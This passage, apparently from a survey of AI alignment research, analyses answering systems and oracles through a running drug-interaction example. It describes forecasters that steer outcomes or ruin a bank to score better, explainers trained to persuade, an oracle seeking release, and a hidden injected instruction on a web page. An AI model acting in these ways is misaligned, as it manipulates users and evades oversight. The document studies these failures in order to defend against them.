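The value rule gets all four cases right, but only because the example gives it correct numbers. In practice it needs the patient's plan, beliefs and values, and an error about any of them can prevent a warning. If the system wrongly assumes the patient already separates the medicines, it calculates a gain of zero and gives no warning, while the crude checklist would have caught the problem.

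The rule also leaves stubborn patients unwarned. If the system predicts that this patient will take both medicines whatever it says, telling them changes nothing, so the gain is zero and the system omits the warning. Most people would think the patient should hear it anyway. One remedy is for the system to assume that anyone who learns the fact will choose whatever is best by their own values. It would still predict what the patient will do without the warning, but not how they will respond to it. This would also address another risk, which is that a system that predicts reactions could start choosing its words to produce them.

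A sensible designer might combine the rules by having the system always mention a short list of severe interactions and use the value rule for everything else. Some patients would spend a few extra seconds reading, but the list would protect others from mistakes in the user model.

### Gaps that nobody listed

All of these rules rank facts that are already on a list of candidates. In the fourth row of the table, the value rule finds the new interaction only if something has put it on that list. *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) argues that finding the candidates is the neglected part of the problem. AI systems usually represent ignorance as uncertainty about variables they already have. If a relevant variable is missing, the system can be confident, and even well calibrated, without taking it into account. For example, a system that considers only the dose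 and the time of day might be quite sure of its answer without ever checking for other medicines.

A person can ask about known unknowns, but not about unknown unknowns, because they don't realise there is anything to ask. The patient can ask about the time of day, but the second medicine is an unknown unknown for them, though it need not be one for the system.

Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *PROPER Agents*, built a system to find gaps of this kind. It starts with an ordinary draft answer from a language model and improves it in three stages:

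1. A model trained on examples of successful help proposes considerations, which the paper calls "dimensions", that the user did not mention.
2. A ranking program chooses a fixed number of them.
3. Another model works the chosen considerations into the draft, with instructions to add little and to ask at most one question.

The ranking program chooses the set of considerations with the highest score:

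Score = Σ log P(d | u) − λ₁ Σ max sim(d, e) − λ₂ Σ sim(dᵢ, dⱼ)

P(d | u) is the first model's confidence that consideration d belongs in an answer to this user. The second term compares each candidate with requests the draft did not address. Kaur and colleagues say this term favours candidates close to those requests, but the printed formula subtracts it. The third term penalises candidates that resemble each other. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and third terms.

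This score ranks a consideration highly if it usually comes up in good answers to similar questions. It does not measure what the user stands to lose or whether the information would change their decision, so common advice can outrank a warning about a rare but lethal interaction.

Kaur and colleagues tested the system on medical questions, programming problems and online shopping, with GPT-5 scoring each answer from 0 to 5. On the medical questions, ProPer raised a small Llama model's average score from 2.19 to 3.86, and its answer beat the plain model's in 89% of cases. A small Qwen model's average rose from 2.93 to 4.03. The gains were smaller in programming, where Llama rose from 1.26 to 2.13 and Qwen from 2.24 to 2.84. With ProPer, the Llama model beat GPT-4 on 70% of the medical questions but only 31% of the programming problems. The weaker programming results make sense if a programming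 problem already states nearly everything that matters.

Removing the model that proposes considerations lowered the scores more than removing the ranking program did. On this measure at least, having the right candidates seems to matter more than ranking them.

The scores are weaker evidence that users learned anything they needed to know. GPT-5 judged the answers partly on how well they volunteered guidance, which is what ProPer adds. ProPer also treats a topic as a gap in the user's knowledge if the conversation doesn't mention it, but people often leave out things they know. In one example, someone with type 1 diabetes asked what was likely to happen if they caught the coronavirus. ProPer's answer added vaccination, avoiding crowds and the risks of other conditions, and GPT-5 rated it above the alternatives. A person who has lived with diabetes for years may well have heard all of this.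 A better test would record what people believe and plan before they read the answer, then check whether the added facts were new to them and relevant to their decision.

### When the system should ask the user

The system often lacks facts that the user knows. The patient's question doesn't reveal which other medicines they take, and the system may have no record of them. It can ask, but questions take the user's time too.

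Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a calculation that a language model can carry out while it talks to a user. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want or the condition they might have. It works out how well the best available action would do if it acted now. Then, for each question it might ask, it imagines the possible replies, updates its probabilities after each one, and works out how well it could do then. The value of a question q is the average improvement:

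VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b after y) − V(b)

Here y is a possible reply, b is the system's current set of probabilities, and V is the expected value of the best action given those probabilities. The system asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts on its current probabilities.

Suppose the two medicines in the earlier example interact only at the higher of two doses, which 60% of patients take, and this is why the system put the chance of an interaction at 0.6. If the system doesn't ask about the dose, the best plan is to separate the medicines, which has a value of 8. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the patient reports the higher dose and should separate them (8), and a 40% chance that the patient reports the lower dose and can take them together (10). The average is 8.8, so asking adds 0.8. If having to answer reduces the value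 to the patient by 1, the system should give the warning without asking.

A simpler option than either asking or acting is to tell the patient to separate the medicines if they take the higher dose. The patient can check the label, so they get the benefit of the question without having to answer it. This works whenever the user can easily check the condition, though an answer with ten such conditions would be hard to use.

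Dong and colleagues tested their method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. The models had to guess an animal from 100 possibilities, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which flight a user would prefer, and buy a product from an incomplete description. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, so a good method should allow more questions in the diagnosis task. The comparison methods asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide when to stop, or stopped once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

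The new method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the comparison methods to each task. It did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. With Gemini on the combined animal and disease task, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative when each question carried a penalty of 0.05. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking no questions scored 0.

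A system with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects a net gain, so on average it should not do worse than a system that never asks. Gemini probably did worse because it overestimated what it would gain from the replies. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is unfortunate because the calculation is most useful where mistakes are serious.

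*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can tell how much information they are missing. Its test has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In most of them, the researchers hid a known number of facts, k, that together determine the answer. For instance, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Learning whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers would tell all four apart, so k is 3, although the first fact is enough if the animal is a shark.

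In the logic problems, models labeled an incomplete problem complete in only 0.6% of cases, but they misjudged how much was missing. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. When asked to choose the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two facts missing, or 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

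These failures came from stopping the questions too soon, not from poor reasoning, because the models solved the logic problems when they received the missing facts. A bad first question did little harm. For 12 of 14 models, runs in which only the second question asked about a needed fact succeeded nearly as often as runs in which the first one did.

The medical problems followed diagnostic pathways from textbooks and clinical guidelines, in which one finding determines what to ask next. For example, a doctor needs to know whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic before choosing an examination. Models that collected all the right facts in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers. A checklist that gathers facts in no particular order would therefore be inadequate, even if it included every relevant item.

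The models in the study included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer ones may well do better. The study also gives a reason to be careful with older results. On MediQ, an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. A system can therefore score high on such a test by guessing well, without finding out what is unusual about the patient.

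Real users seem to welcome questions if the system also gives them something in return. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes a Google prototype that asks up to three questions per turn and shows its best answer so far in a separate column. In a randomised study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both this prototype and an ordinary Gemini model. They preferred the prototype for its helpfulness, relevance and grasp of their goals. When they wanted to understand the cause of a symptom, their conversations with it averaged 4.96 turns, against 3.29 with the ordinary model. The study did not measure whether people made better decisions. In earlier interviews, people often struggled to describe their health problems. Schaekermann and Sayres suggest that it may be hard to know which details are relevant without medical training.

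A user's question is only partial evidence of what the user needs, and it matters less as the system gets better evidence. A pharmacist with the patient's full record would mention the interaction when handing over the tablets, before the patient asked anything. A system that did the same would no longer strictly be a question-answering system, because it would decide when to speak. The patient could keep that decision by asking a broader question, such as "Is there anything I should know before I take this tonight?"

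## What parts would a complete answering system need?

To answer a patient's question, a system has to read the question, find the fact the patient lacks, predict what will happen, compare options and put the result into words the patient can use. A goal could enter at any of these points. Following a question through these parts shows which ones choose something for its effects and which only calculate.

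### A planner that only reports

In discussion with Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky sketched a general version of Google Maps in pseudo-code, which is a program written for people to read rather than for a computer to run. In simplified form:

```
U = a scoring rule for what the user wants
for each possible action A:
    outcome = predicted result of A, given the data
    score = U(outcome)
    if this is the highest score so far, remember A
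report the remembered action
```

Karnofsky assumed that the program would understand requests about as well as a person does. It would also predict about as well, but on much faster hardware and with more data than anyone could read. Besides naming the chosen action, the program's last line breaks it into its components and shows the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions.

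Suppose a patient asks how to fit two medicines into the day. The possible actions are timetables, and the program picks the one with the best predicted outcome if the patient follows it. But like the route planner, it doesn't choose what to display based on how seeing it will affect the reader.

This depends on what the list of actions contains. If a programmer added sentences that the system could display, the loop would run with its code unchanged. It would compare the sentences by what they would lead the patient to do and pick the most effective one, whether or not it was true.

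### Four unexplained parts

Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that the sketch relies on four parts whose workings it leaves out:

- a way to grasp what the user is aiming at
- a world model that predicts the results of actions
- a planner that finds a good action without checking every possible one
- a function that explains the result to the user

Yudkowsky called these parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they work. An agent would need most of them too, so he expected a reporting planner and an agent to look much more alike on the inside than on the outside.

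The planner is necessary because real problems have far too many possible actions for a program to try them all. Even route-finding programs avoid checking every route. A* search, a common method, estimates the distance left on each partial route and extends the most promising routes first. Faster variants guarantee only that the route they find is within a certain factor of the best.

Solutions to a Rubik's Cube are easy to check but hard to find, because there is no simple way to measure how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. Researchers took about thirty years to develop a program that could solve any position in at most 20 turns. On problems like this, a system's recommendation depends partly on what the user wants and partly on which answers its search finds easily. This doesn't give the system a goal, but it does mean that the "best" answer is the best one the search found,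 and a better one may exist.

The world model has a different problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent. AIXI predicts its next sensory input by weighing a vast number of possible programs, and nobody has specified what anything inside those programs stands for. Such a model might predict every reading on a patient's heart monitor without having any part that a doctor could identify as the heart, so people could not easily ask it about anything except future readings.

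### Why explaining the result is hard

The explaining function may be the hardest part to build, although it looks like the easiest. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program scored with a formula. A person can't check a tree that large. A system might also propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer, but nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold into the right shape. A laboratory could make the protein and find out, but that wouldn't show whether the system's reasons were good.

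One remedy is to reward explanations that people understand. The system would then predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs and display the one that brought those beliefs closest to the truth. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a program does more than show its results. It chooses its words for their effect on the user, which is steering, even if the intended effect is good.

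The choice of score matters because a system can score well and still behave badly. If it scores only how accurately the user understands its predictions, it might do serious harm. In an example from the debate, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system confidently reports that the patient will soon die. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost. If the system scores only how well things turn out, it might tell a useful lie. If it scores how happy the user is, it might recommend drugs.

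Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had often solved the problem of explaining its answers. Google Maps doesn't reason as a driver does, yet drivers can read its map and see why a route is slow. But its programmers knew in advance that every answer would be a route, so they could design one display by hand. A general system would have to work out what to show for questions about taxes, proteins or legal disputes.

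Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms and would have been much harder to explain than a route. Karnofsky suspected that its builders did have good tools for seeing why it made its recommendations, but neither he nor Yudkowsky settled the point.

Karnofsky's reply is good for the patient, though. Warnings about drug interactions nearly always need the same few items, such as the names of the medicines, the doses at which they interact, the likely harm and what to do instead. Designers can write a standard display of these items once and test it on patients. No part of the running system then has to choose words for their effect, although the designers did when they wrote the display.

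### Separating claims from facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a general system of this kind. The design revises the Scientist AI from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which had two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions.

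The revised design begins by labelling its data. Most text consists of people's statements, some of which are false, so a step called contextualization turns "x" into "someone claimed x" and adds the source, place of publication and date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page which stated that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². The system would record as a fact that the page made this statement, but it can give a very low probability to the statement being true.

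Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that somebody ran, and proven statements go into the data as plain facts. Everything else counts as a claim by default. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a particular person said "Hello!"

The same labelling may give some protection against hostile text. A web page about a medicine might contain a hidden instruction to tell readers the medicine is safe to take with any other drug. A system that treats text as instructions might obey it. Under this design, the system would instead record that the page contained those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help, but don't claim it would stop every such attack.

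The labelling step doesn't choose anything based on the effects it would have, but the people who supply the data might. If a manufacturer got its own safety claims recorded as measurements, the system would report them as facts, even though it had no goal of its own.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component is the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. This estimate is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability you get by starting with a broad range of theories and giving more weight to those that explain the data well. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

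Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on its starting assumptions, its data and the kinds of theory it can represent, and never on the effects the answers would have. A Predictor that is honest in this sense can still be wrong. The training meant to make it honest is separate from how it runs.

Because the Predictor works with statements in ordinary language, it avoids some of AIXI's problem. A user can ask for the probability that "these medicines interact" without first finding where a program represents the medicines. The user can also ask separately for the probability that "most patients would say these medicines are safe together". When a misconception is common, what most patients would say is very different from what is true, and a language model that imitates its sources can easily confuse the two.

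The Predictor can also supply the user model. "The patient believes these medicines are safe together" and "the patient plans to take both tonight" are statements like any other, so the Predictor can give each a probability.

Some questions are too hard to answer in one step, so a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help. The Predictor then estimates how likely each one is and what follows if it is true. With one intermediate statement z, the calculation is:

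Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose the question is whether taking two medicines together would cause a dangerous reaction. A quick estimate might be 0.2, because most pairs of medicines are harmless. The Explainer generates the statement "the patient takes the higher dose". Suppose the Predictor assigns this statement a probability of 0.6, and assigns a reaction a probability of 0.98 if the patient takes the higher dose and 0.03 otherwise. The new estimate is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60. With many intermediate statements, there are too many combinations of true and false to add up, so the system samples some of them and averages the results.

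If a query involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its intermediate statements. For example, if the context says that a leaflet calls two medicines safe together, the system must consider whether they are. LawZero describes its design as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. The same division of labour lets the Explainer propose statements freely, because it doesn't decide which of them are true.

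This arrangement also partly solves the problem of explanation. The system can show the user the final number and the intermediate statements that produced it, so nobody has to write a persuasive justification afterwards. The 2025 version adds that a person or another AI could ask for the reasons behind any step, as scientists do when they review each other's work.

It is only a partial answer because a long calculation still has to be shortened before a patient can read it. If the Explainer picks the statements that changed the probability most, the summary comes directly from the calculation. If developers instead trained the Explainer on which summaries patients found convincing, it would learn to persuade them, even if every statement it showed was true. The Explainer can also mislead by omission. If it never proposes that the patient takes a second medicine, the Predictor will never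 evaluate that possibility. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a trained network might contain beliefs that it cannot express in words, which neither component would reveal.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold is the code that determines which questions to ask the Predictor and what to do with the results. It can also call other tools, including AI agents that are not fully trusted. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They require the scaffold to make its choices by explicit rules that people can audit.

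One such choice concerns performative predictions, whose publication changes the chance that they come true. The design requires a number that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of releasing it. Sometimes several numbers qualify. For example, a prediction that pharmacies will run out of a medicine may come true because it makes people rush to buy it, while a reassuring prediction might also have come true. The scaffold may then select the prediction that carries less risk of harm, which means choosing an output for its effects, though under a written rule.

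At other times no answer is consistent. Suppose the patient asks how likely they are to have a dangerous reaction tonight and, as in the earlier example, will separate the medicines if the answer is above about 1.8%. If the system answers 60%, the patient separates them and the true chance falls to nearly zero. If it answers 0%, the patient takes them together and the true chance is 60%. When there is no consistent answer, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the one that comes closest. Here that is a figure just above 1.8%, which would keep this patient safe but badly misrepresent the danger.

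A better scaffold would request the probability of a reaction if the patient takes the medicines together. That probability is 60% whatever the patient does after reading it. Conditional questions like this can avoid many performative problems in advice, because people deciding what to do usually need to know what each option would lead to, rather than which one they will choose.

Before the system releases anything, a guardrail asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm H would be if the system gave the answer, and how likely it would be if the system stayed silent. It then calculates:

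Added risk = logit Q(H | c, answer released) − logit Q(H | c, answer withheld)

Here c is the context, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A negative result counts as zero. If the added risk reaches a threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

Suppose a draft reply is only "In the evening, with food". Without the reply, half of patients in this position would call a pharmacist and half would take both medicines, so the chance of harm would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With the reply, all of them would take both, and the chance would be 60%. The odds of harm would rise from 0.43 to 1.5, a factor of 3.5, so the added risk would be log(3.5), or about 1.25. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the reply.

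Now suppose that these patients would take both medicines even if the system stayed silent. The chance of harm is 60% either way, so the incomplete reply adds no risk and the guardrail lets it through. The guardrail only blocks answers that are more harmful than silence. It doesn't check whether adding a warning would reduce the harm. Bengio and colleagues say that their rule assumes silence is the cautious choice, and that cases where silence is itself risky need separate analysis. Such cases are common in medicine, so a guardrail can't replace the search for information gaps.

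Risk also builds up over time. A thousand answers might each add slightly less risk than the threshold allows but together add a lot. Bengio and colleagues think developers must check the total separately.

The guardrail uses the expected effects of an answer to decide whether to release it. Bengio and colleagues intend this, and argue that it is acceptable because people chose the harm to check for and the threshold for blocking an answer, and can inspect both. A system with a guardrail is slightly agentic under the definition used so far. But the guardrail can only block answers, so it has much less influence over outcomes than a system that searches through thousands of possible wordings.

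### Which parts exist?

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it. This is a serious gap because someone has to decide what counts as a direct measurement. A blood pressure reading typed in by a nurse, for example, could be a measurement or the nurse's claim about one.

They likewise define the Predictor and the Explainer by what each must do, and their accuracy results apply as data and computing power grow without limit. They do not present a trained Predictor that meets the requirements. Language models already write out intermediate steps, but ordinary training does not make each step a statement with a reliable probability. The rule for the guardrail is complete, but the guardrail is only as reliable as the numbers it gets from the Predictor. The scaffold is the most familiar part, since programmers already write this kind of code.

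Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero plans to start with the guardrail, a tool that attaches to other companies' models, and may build an entirely new model later. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would estimate whether another system's actions could cause harm and block the risky ones. Because these products would monitor agents, even good results would not be evidence about a system that answers patients' questions.

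### An oracle that never models its own effects

The Scientist AI predicts the effects of its own answers, and its designers try to ensure that only the scaffold and the guardrail act on those predictions. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a stricter design, an oracle that would search its world model for a fixed number of steps and print its best guess without working out what effects that answer would have. Byrnes argued that such an oracle could never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, because doing so requires some expectation of how the person will react.

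Byrnes suggested, for example, asking an oracle for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. If the oracle described a researcher combining two existing therapies, people could try the combination themselves. Byrnes also imagined a world model that people could browse like an encyclopedia, testing hypothetical events by looking up how the people and institutions involved would respond.

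*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) assumes that people could make a safe oracle and argues that it would be worth having. Byrnes, who wrote the essay, said that how to build such an oracle was an open question. One commenter objected that the idea sounds coherent in words but stops making sense once someone tries to write the algorithm. In 2022, Byrnes added a note that the essay contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

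Part of the difficulty is that a good world model covers everything that affects the future, which may include the oracle. If a hospital uses the oracle every day, an accurate forecast of next month's drug reactions depends on what the oracle will tell patients. The oracle must either ignore its own influence and get the forecast wrong, or model that influence and lose the property that made it safe. The 2025 version of the Scientist AI suggests asking instead what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no effect. The forecast then describes that imagined world rather than the real one, but users can at least know this.

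Byrnes's oracle also could not run the guardrail, because the guardrail has to predict how an answer will affect the user. The oracle could not foresee that a clumsy warning would frighten a patient into stopping all their medicines, though it also could not frighten them into it deliberately. For most medical questions, designers could deal with this by testing the wording of warnings in advance. The problem is worse for unusual questions, because nobody has tested the warnings for them.

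Finding information gaps is easier to reconcile with Byrnes's proposal, as long as the system assumes that an informed patient would choose well by their own values. The system then never has to predict how the patient will react to a particular sentence.

### The medicine question from start to finish

One could combine these ideas into a single system for the patient who asks what time of day to take a medicine:

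1. The intake step records that the patient asked the question and that the pharmacy's file lists a second medicine. It labels both as claims, since the file may be out of date.
2. The scaffold asks the Predictor about the patient. The Predictor gives a high probability to "the patient plans to take both medicines this evening" and a low one to "the patient knows that they may interact".
3. The Explainer proposes considerations that might matter, including food, drowsiness, the second medicine and the dose.
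4. The Predictor estimates the effect of each. It puts the chance of a dangerous reaction at 60% if the patient takes both medicines together.
5. The scaffold ranks the information gaps and keeps the interaction, because knowing about it would change the patient's plan for the better.
6. A fixed template turns the result into words: "Take it in the evening, with food. Your file also lists a second medicine. At the higher dose, the two can cause a dangerous reaction, so take them several hours apart." The patient can open a list of the statements behind the warning.
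7. The guardrail compares releasing this reply with staying silent. The reply lowers the risk, so the system sends it.

The system uses expected effects in steps 5 and 7, where it judges which facts would improve the patient's decision and whether the reply could do harm. It never searches for the wording most likely to change the patient's behaviour. A hospital could avoid using expected effects entirely by replacing the ranking with a checklist and removing the guardrail, but its patients would miss some warnings and receive some harmful answers.

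| Part | Job | Does it choose anything for its effects? | How a goal could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Labels who claimed what | No | Someone selects or mislabels sources to favour a conclusion |
| Predictor | Gives the probability of a statement | No, if training works as intended | Training rewards answers for what they lead to, or produces a hidden goal by accident |
| Explainer | Proposes considerations and intermediate statements | No, if it proposes whatever improves the estimate | Training favours statements that users find convincing |
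| Scaffold | Decides what to ask and which tools to call | Only where its written rules require it | A programmer adds a target, or the scaffold passes the work to an agent |
| Gap ranking | Selects the facts to mention | Yes, if it estimates their value to the patient; no, if it follows a checklist | The score includes something other than the patient's interests, such as sales |
| Display | Puts the result into words | No, if it uses a fixed template | A model trained on user approval rewrites the text |
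| Guardrail | Withholds harmful answers | Yes | The owner counts embarrassment to the company as a harm |

An auditor could find a sales target by reading the ranking code, and could compare the template with what patients see. The Predictor and the Explainer are trained networks, so nobody can check them for a goal in the same way.

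## Can a system be trained to have no stake in the effects of its answers?

If nobody can inspect a trained network for goals, a lot depends on how developers train it. The obvious approach is to reward the system only for accuracy, so that it has no reason to favour one outcome over another. This works as long as the answers don't affect the events they describe. If they do, the system can also improve its score by giving answers that make events easier to predict.

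### How a reward for accuracy can favour a disaster

A scoring rule is a formula that compares a forecast with what happened. One common rule is squared error. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected error is:

Expected error = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain does best by saying 30%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest forecasts get the best expected score.

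Now suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 0.5, customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money and it fails with probability 0.98. Two forecasts are therefore accurate once the newspaper publishes them:

- Forecasting 0.1 has an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.
- Forecasting 0.98 has an expected error of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196.

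A forecaster that takes its own influence into account gets a better score by ruining the bank, because near-certain events are easier to predict than uncertain ones. It can do this without lying or having any hostility toward the bank. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case, that a dead person is much more predictable than a live one.

The forecaster may also score better by being inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after publication. They prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point. For example, suppose a 30% forecast of another bank's failure would be accurate, and each percentage point cut from the forecast lowers the chance of failure by a quarter of a point.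 Forecasting 30% has an expected error of 0.21. Forecasting 20% lowers the true chance to 27.5% and has an expected error of 0.205. The 20% forecast is too low, but it scores better because it makes the bank safer, and a safer bank is easier to predict.

Whether a real system would do this depends on how it came to make its forecasts. Ordinary training adjusts a network to match records of the past, which its forecasts can't change. But Hudson lists four ways in which a system could still come to exploit its influence:

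- It searches through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- Some other process, such as competition between companies, selects the systems that score best in use.
- It learns from historical data, but then goes into use where it knows it can affect events.
- Developers build it with a method other than the usual gradual adjustment.

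People could easily select a system by accident for the influence of its answers. A newspaper might try ten forecasting systems for a year and keep the most accurate. If one of them scored best because its gloomy forecasts caused several of the failures it predicted, the newspaper would be selecting it for that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues find that a system can avoid these incentives if each round of training treats the latest results as fixed. Under suitable conditions, repeating this training leads to a fixed point. If the initial forecast for the first bank is 0.4, banks like it fail 10% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.1 and stays there. If the initial forecast is 0.6, the next one is 0.98. The training neither favours nor avoids the bank's failure, and how likely the bank is to fail depends on the initial forecast.

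### Better scoring rules

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve the same accuracy.

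Even the yes-or-no rules favour one fixed point over another, since the forecaster scores best at either the highest or the lowest. Designers could make the rule favour the bank's survival, but this would give the forecaster a stake in the outcome, though a benign one. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where forecasts may be audited.

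*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests scoring the gap between the forecast and the true probability. The forecasts of 0.1 and 0.98 both have a gap of zero, so ruining the bank no longer improves the score.

Nobody can observe a true probability directly, but repeated outcomes can be used to estimate the gap between it and the forecast. Suppose two similar banks receive the same forecast p, and each fails independently with probability q. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a bank that fails and 0 for one that survives. The average value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is then (p − q)², the squared gap. This method needs comparable cases under the same forecast, which are hard to find for rare events. The two accurate forecasts also get the same score, so something else has to determine which one the system gives.

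### Forecasting what each option would lead to

Another solution is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, such as how likely a reaction is if the patient takes both medicines together. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct forecast always exists if the conditions in the question cover every way the forecast could affect the outcome. For example, the forecast "many Covid-19 cases without social distancing, few with it" can stay correct whatever the government does after reading it.

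Scoring these forecasts raises another problem, because we can only check the forecast for the option somebody chose. In an example Hudson takes from earlier work, one option has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the other has 25%. Suppose they are treatments A and B, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens. If the forecaster is honest, the patient chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives A a 20% chance, the patient chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because B usually fails and its outcome is therefore easier to predict.

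Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the other's. The patient judges each treatment by the more favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters say that A works 20% of the time and are honest about B. The patient chooses B and both forecasters get zero. If one of them switches to the truth about A, the patient chooses A. The honest forecaster's own score then averages −0.69 and the other's averages −0.92, so the honest forecaster's final score averages about 0.22. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the patient towards B, because that would raise both forecasters' own scores equally. They can't both gain by colluding, because their final scores always add up to zero.

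Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. With an ordinary score, models became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the simulated user chose, but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions. The user's results soon stopped improving. With the competitive score, predictions across all actions kept getting more accurate, and the user's results kept improving. Competition also reduced steering in a model that had already learned it. Hudson deliberately trained the models through their effect on the user's choice, so the experiment tests the remedy but does not show how often ordinary training causes the problem.

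The method requires a detailed list of options. If the options are only restaurants, a forecaster can still influence which dish the customer orders. For the patient, the options would have to include taking the medicines several hours apart, so someone would already need to know that timing mattered. The main proofs also assume that the forecasters have the same accurate information.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

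Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a much more pessimistic assumption. They imagine an extremely intelligent oracle that can get the highest possible reward by persuading people to release it. Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a machine can later check, such as a company's share price in three months.
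2. The oracle produces an answer.
3. A random process usually switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, the process hides the answer from everyone instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from persuading anybody. It also has to answer before it knows whether its answer will be erased. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody reads the prediction. If the first bank has a 10% chance of failing when the newspaper publishes nothing, the oracle will answer 0.1.

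In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For instance, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions, so its error fell to zero when the predictions were hidden but not when people saw them.

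This is a drawback for an investor, but it could be useful for a patient. If nobody warns the patient, they will take both medicines, so the oracle will predict a 60% chance of a reaction. The patient can then avoid the reaction. But an erasure withholds the warning from a real patient so that the oracle can be scored on what happens to them. No hospital should accept that for a severe interaction. Records of reactions from before the oracle existed could provide some of the same information, but not for a new medicine.

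The oracle also learns only from erasures, which are rare by design. It can answer only precise questions whose answers a machine can check. To ask whether a treatment works, people would have to be willing to test the treatment when an erasure occurs. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, since the first one could then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

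### Choosing from a short list

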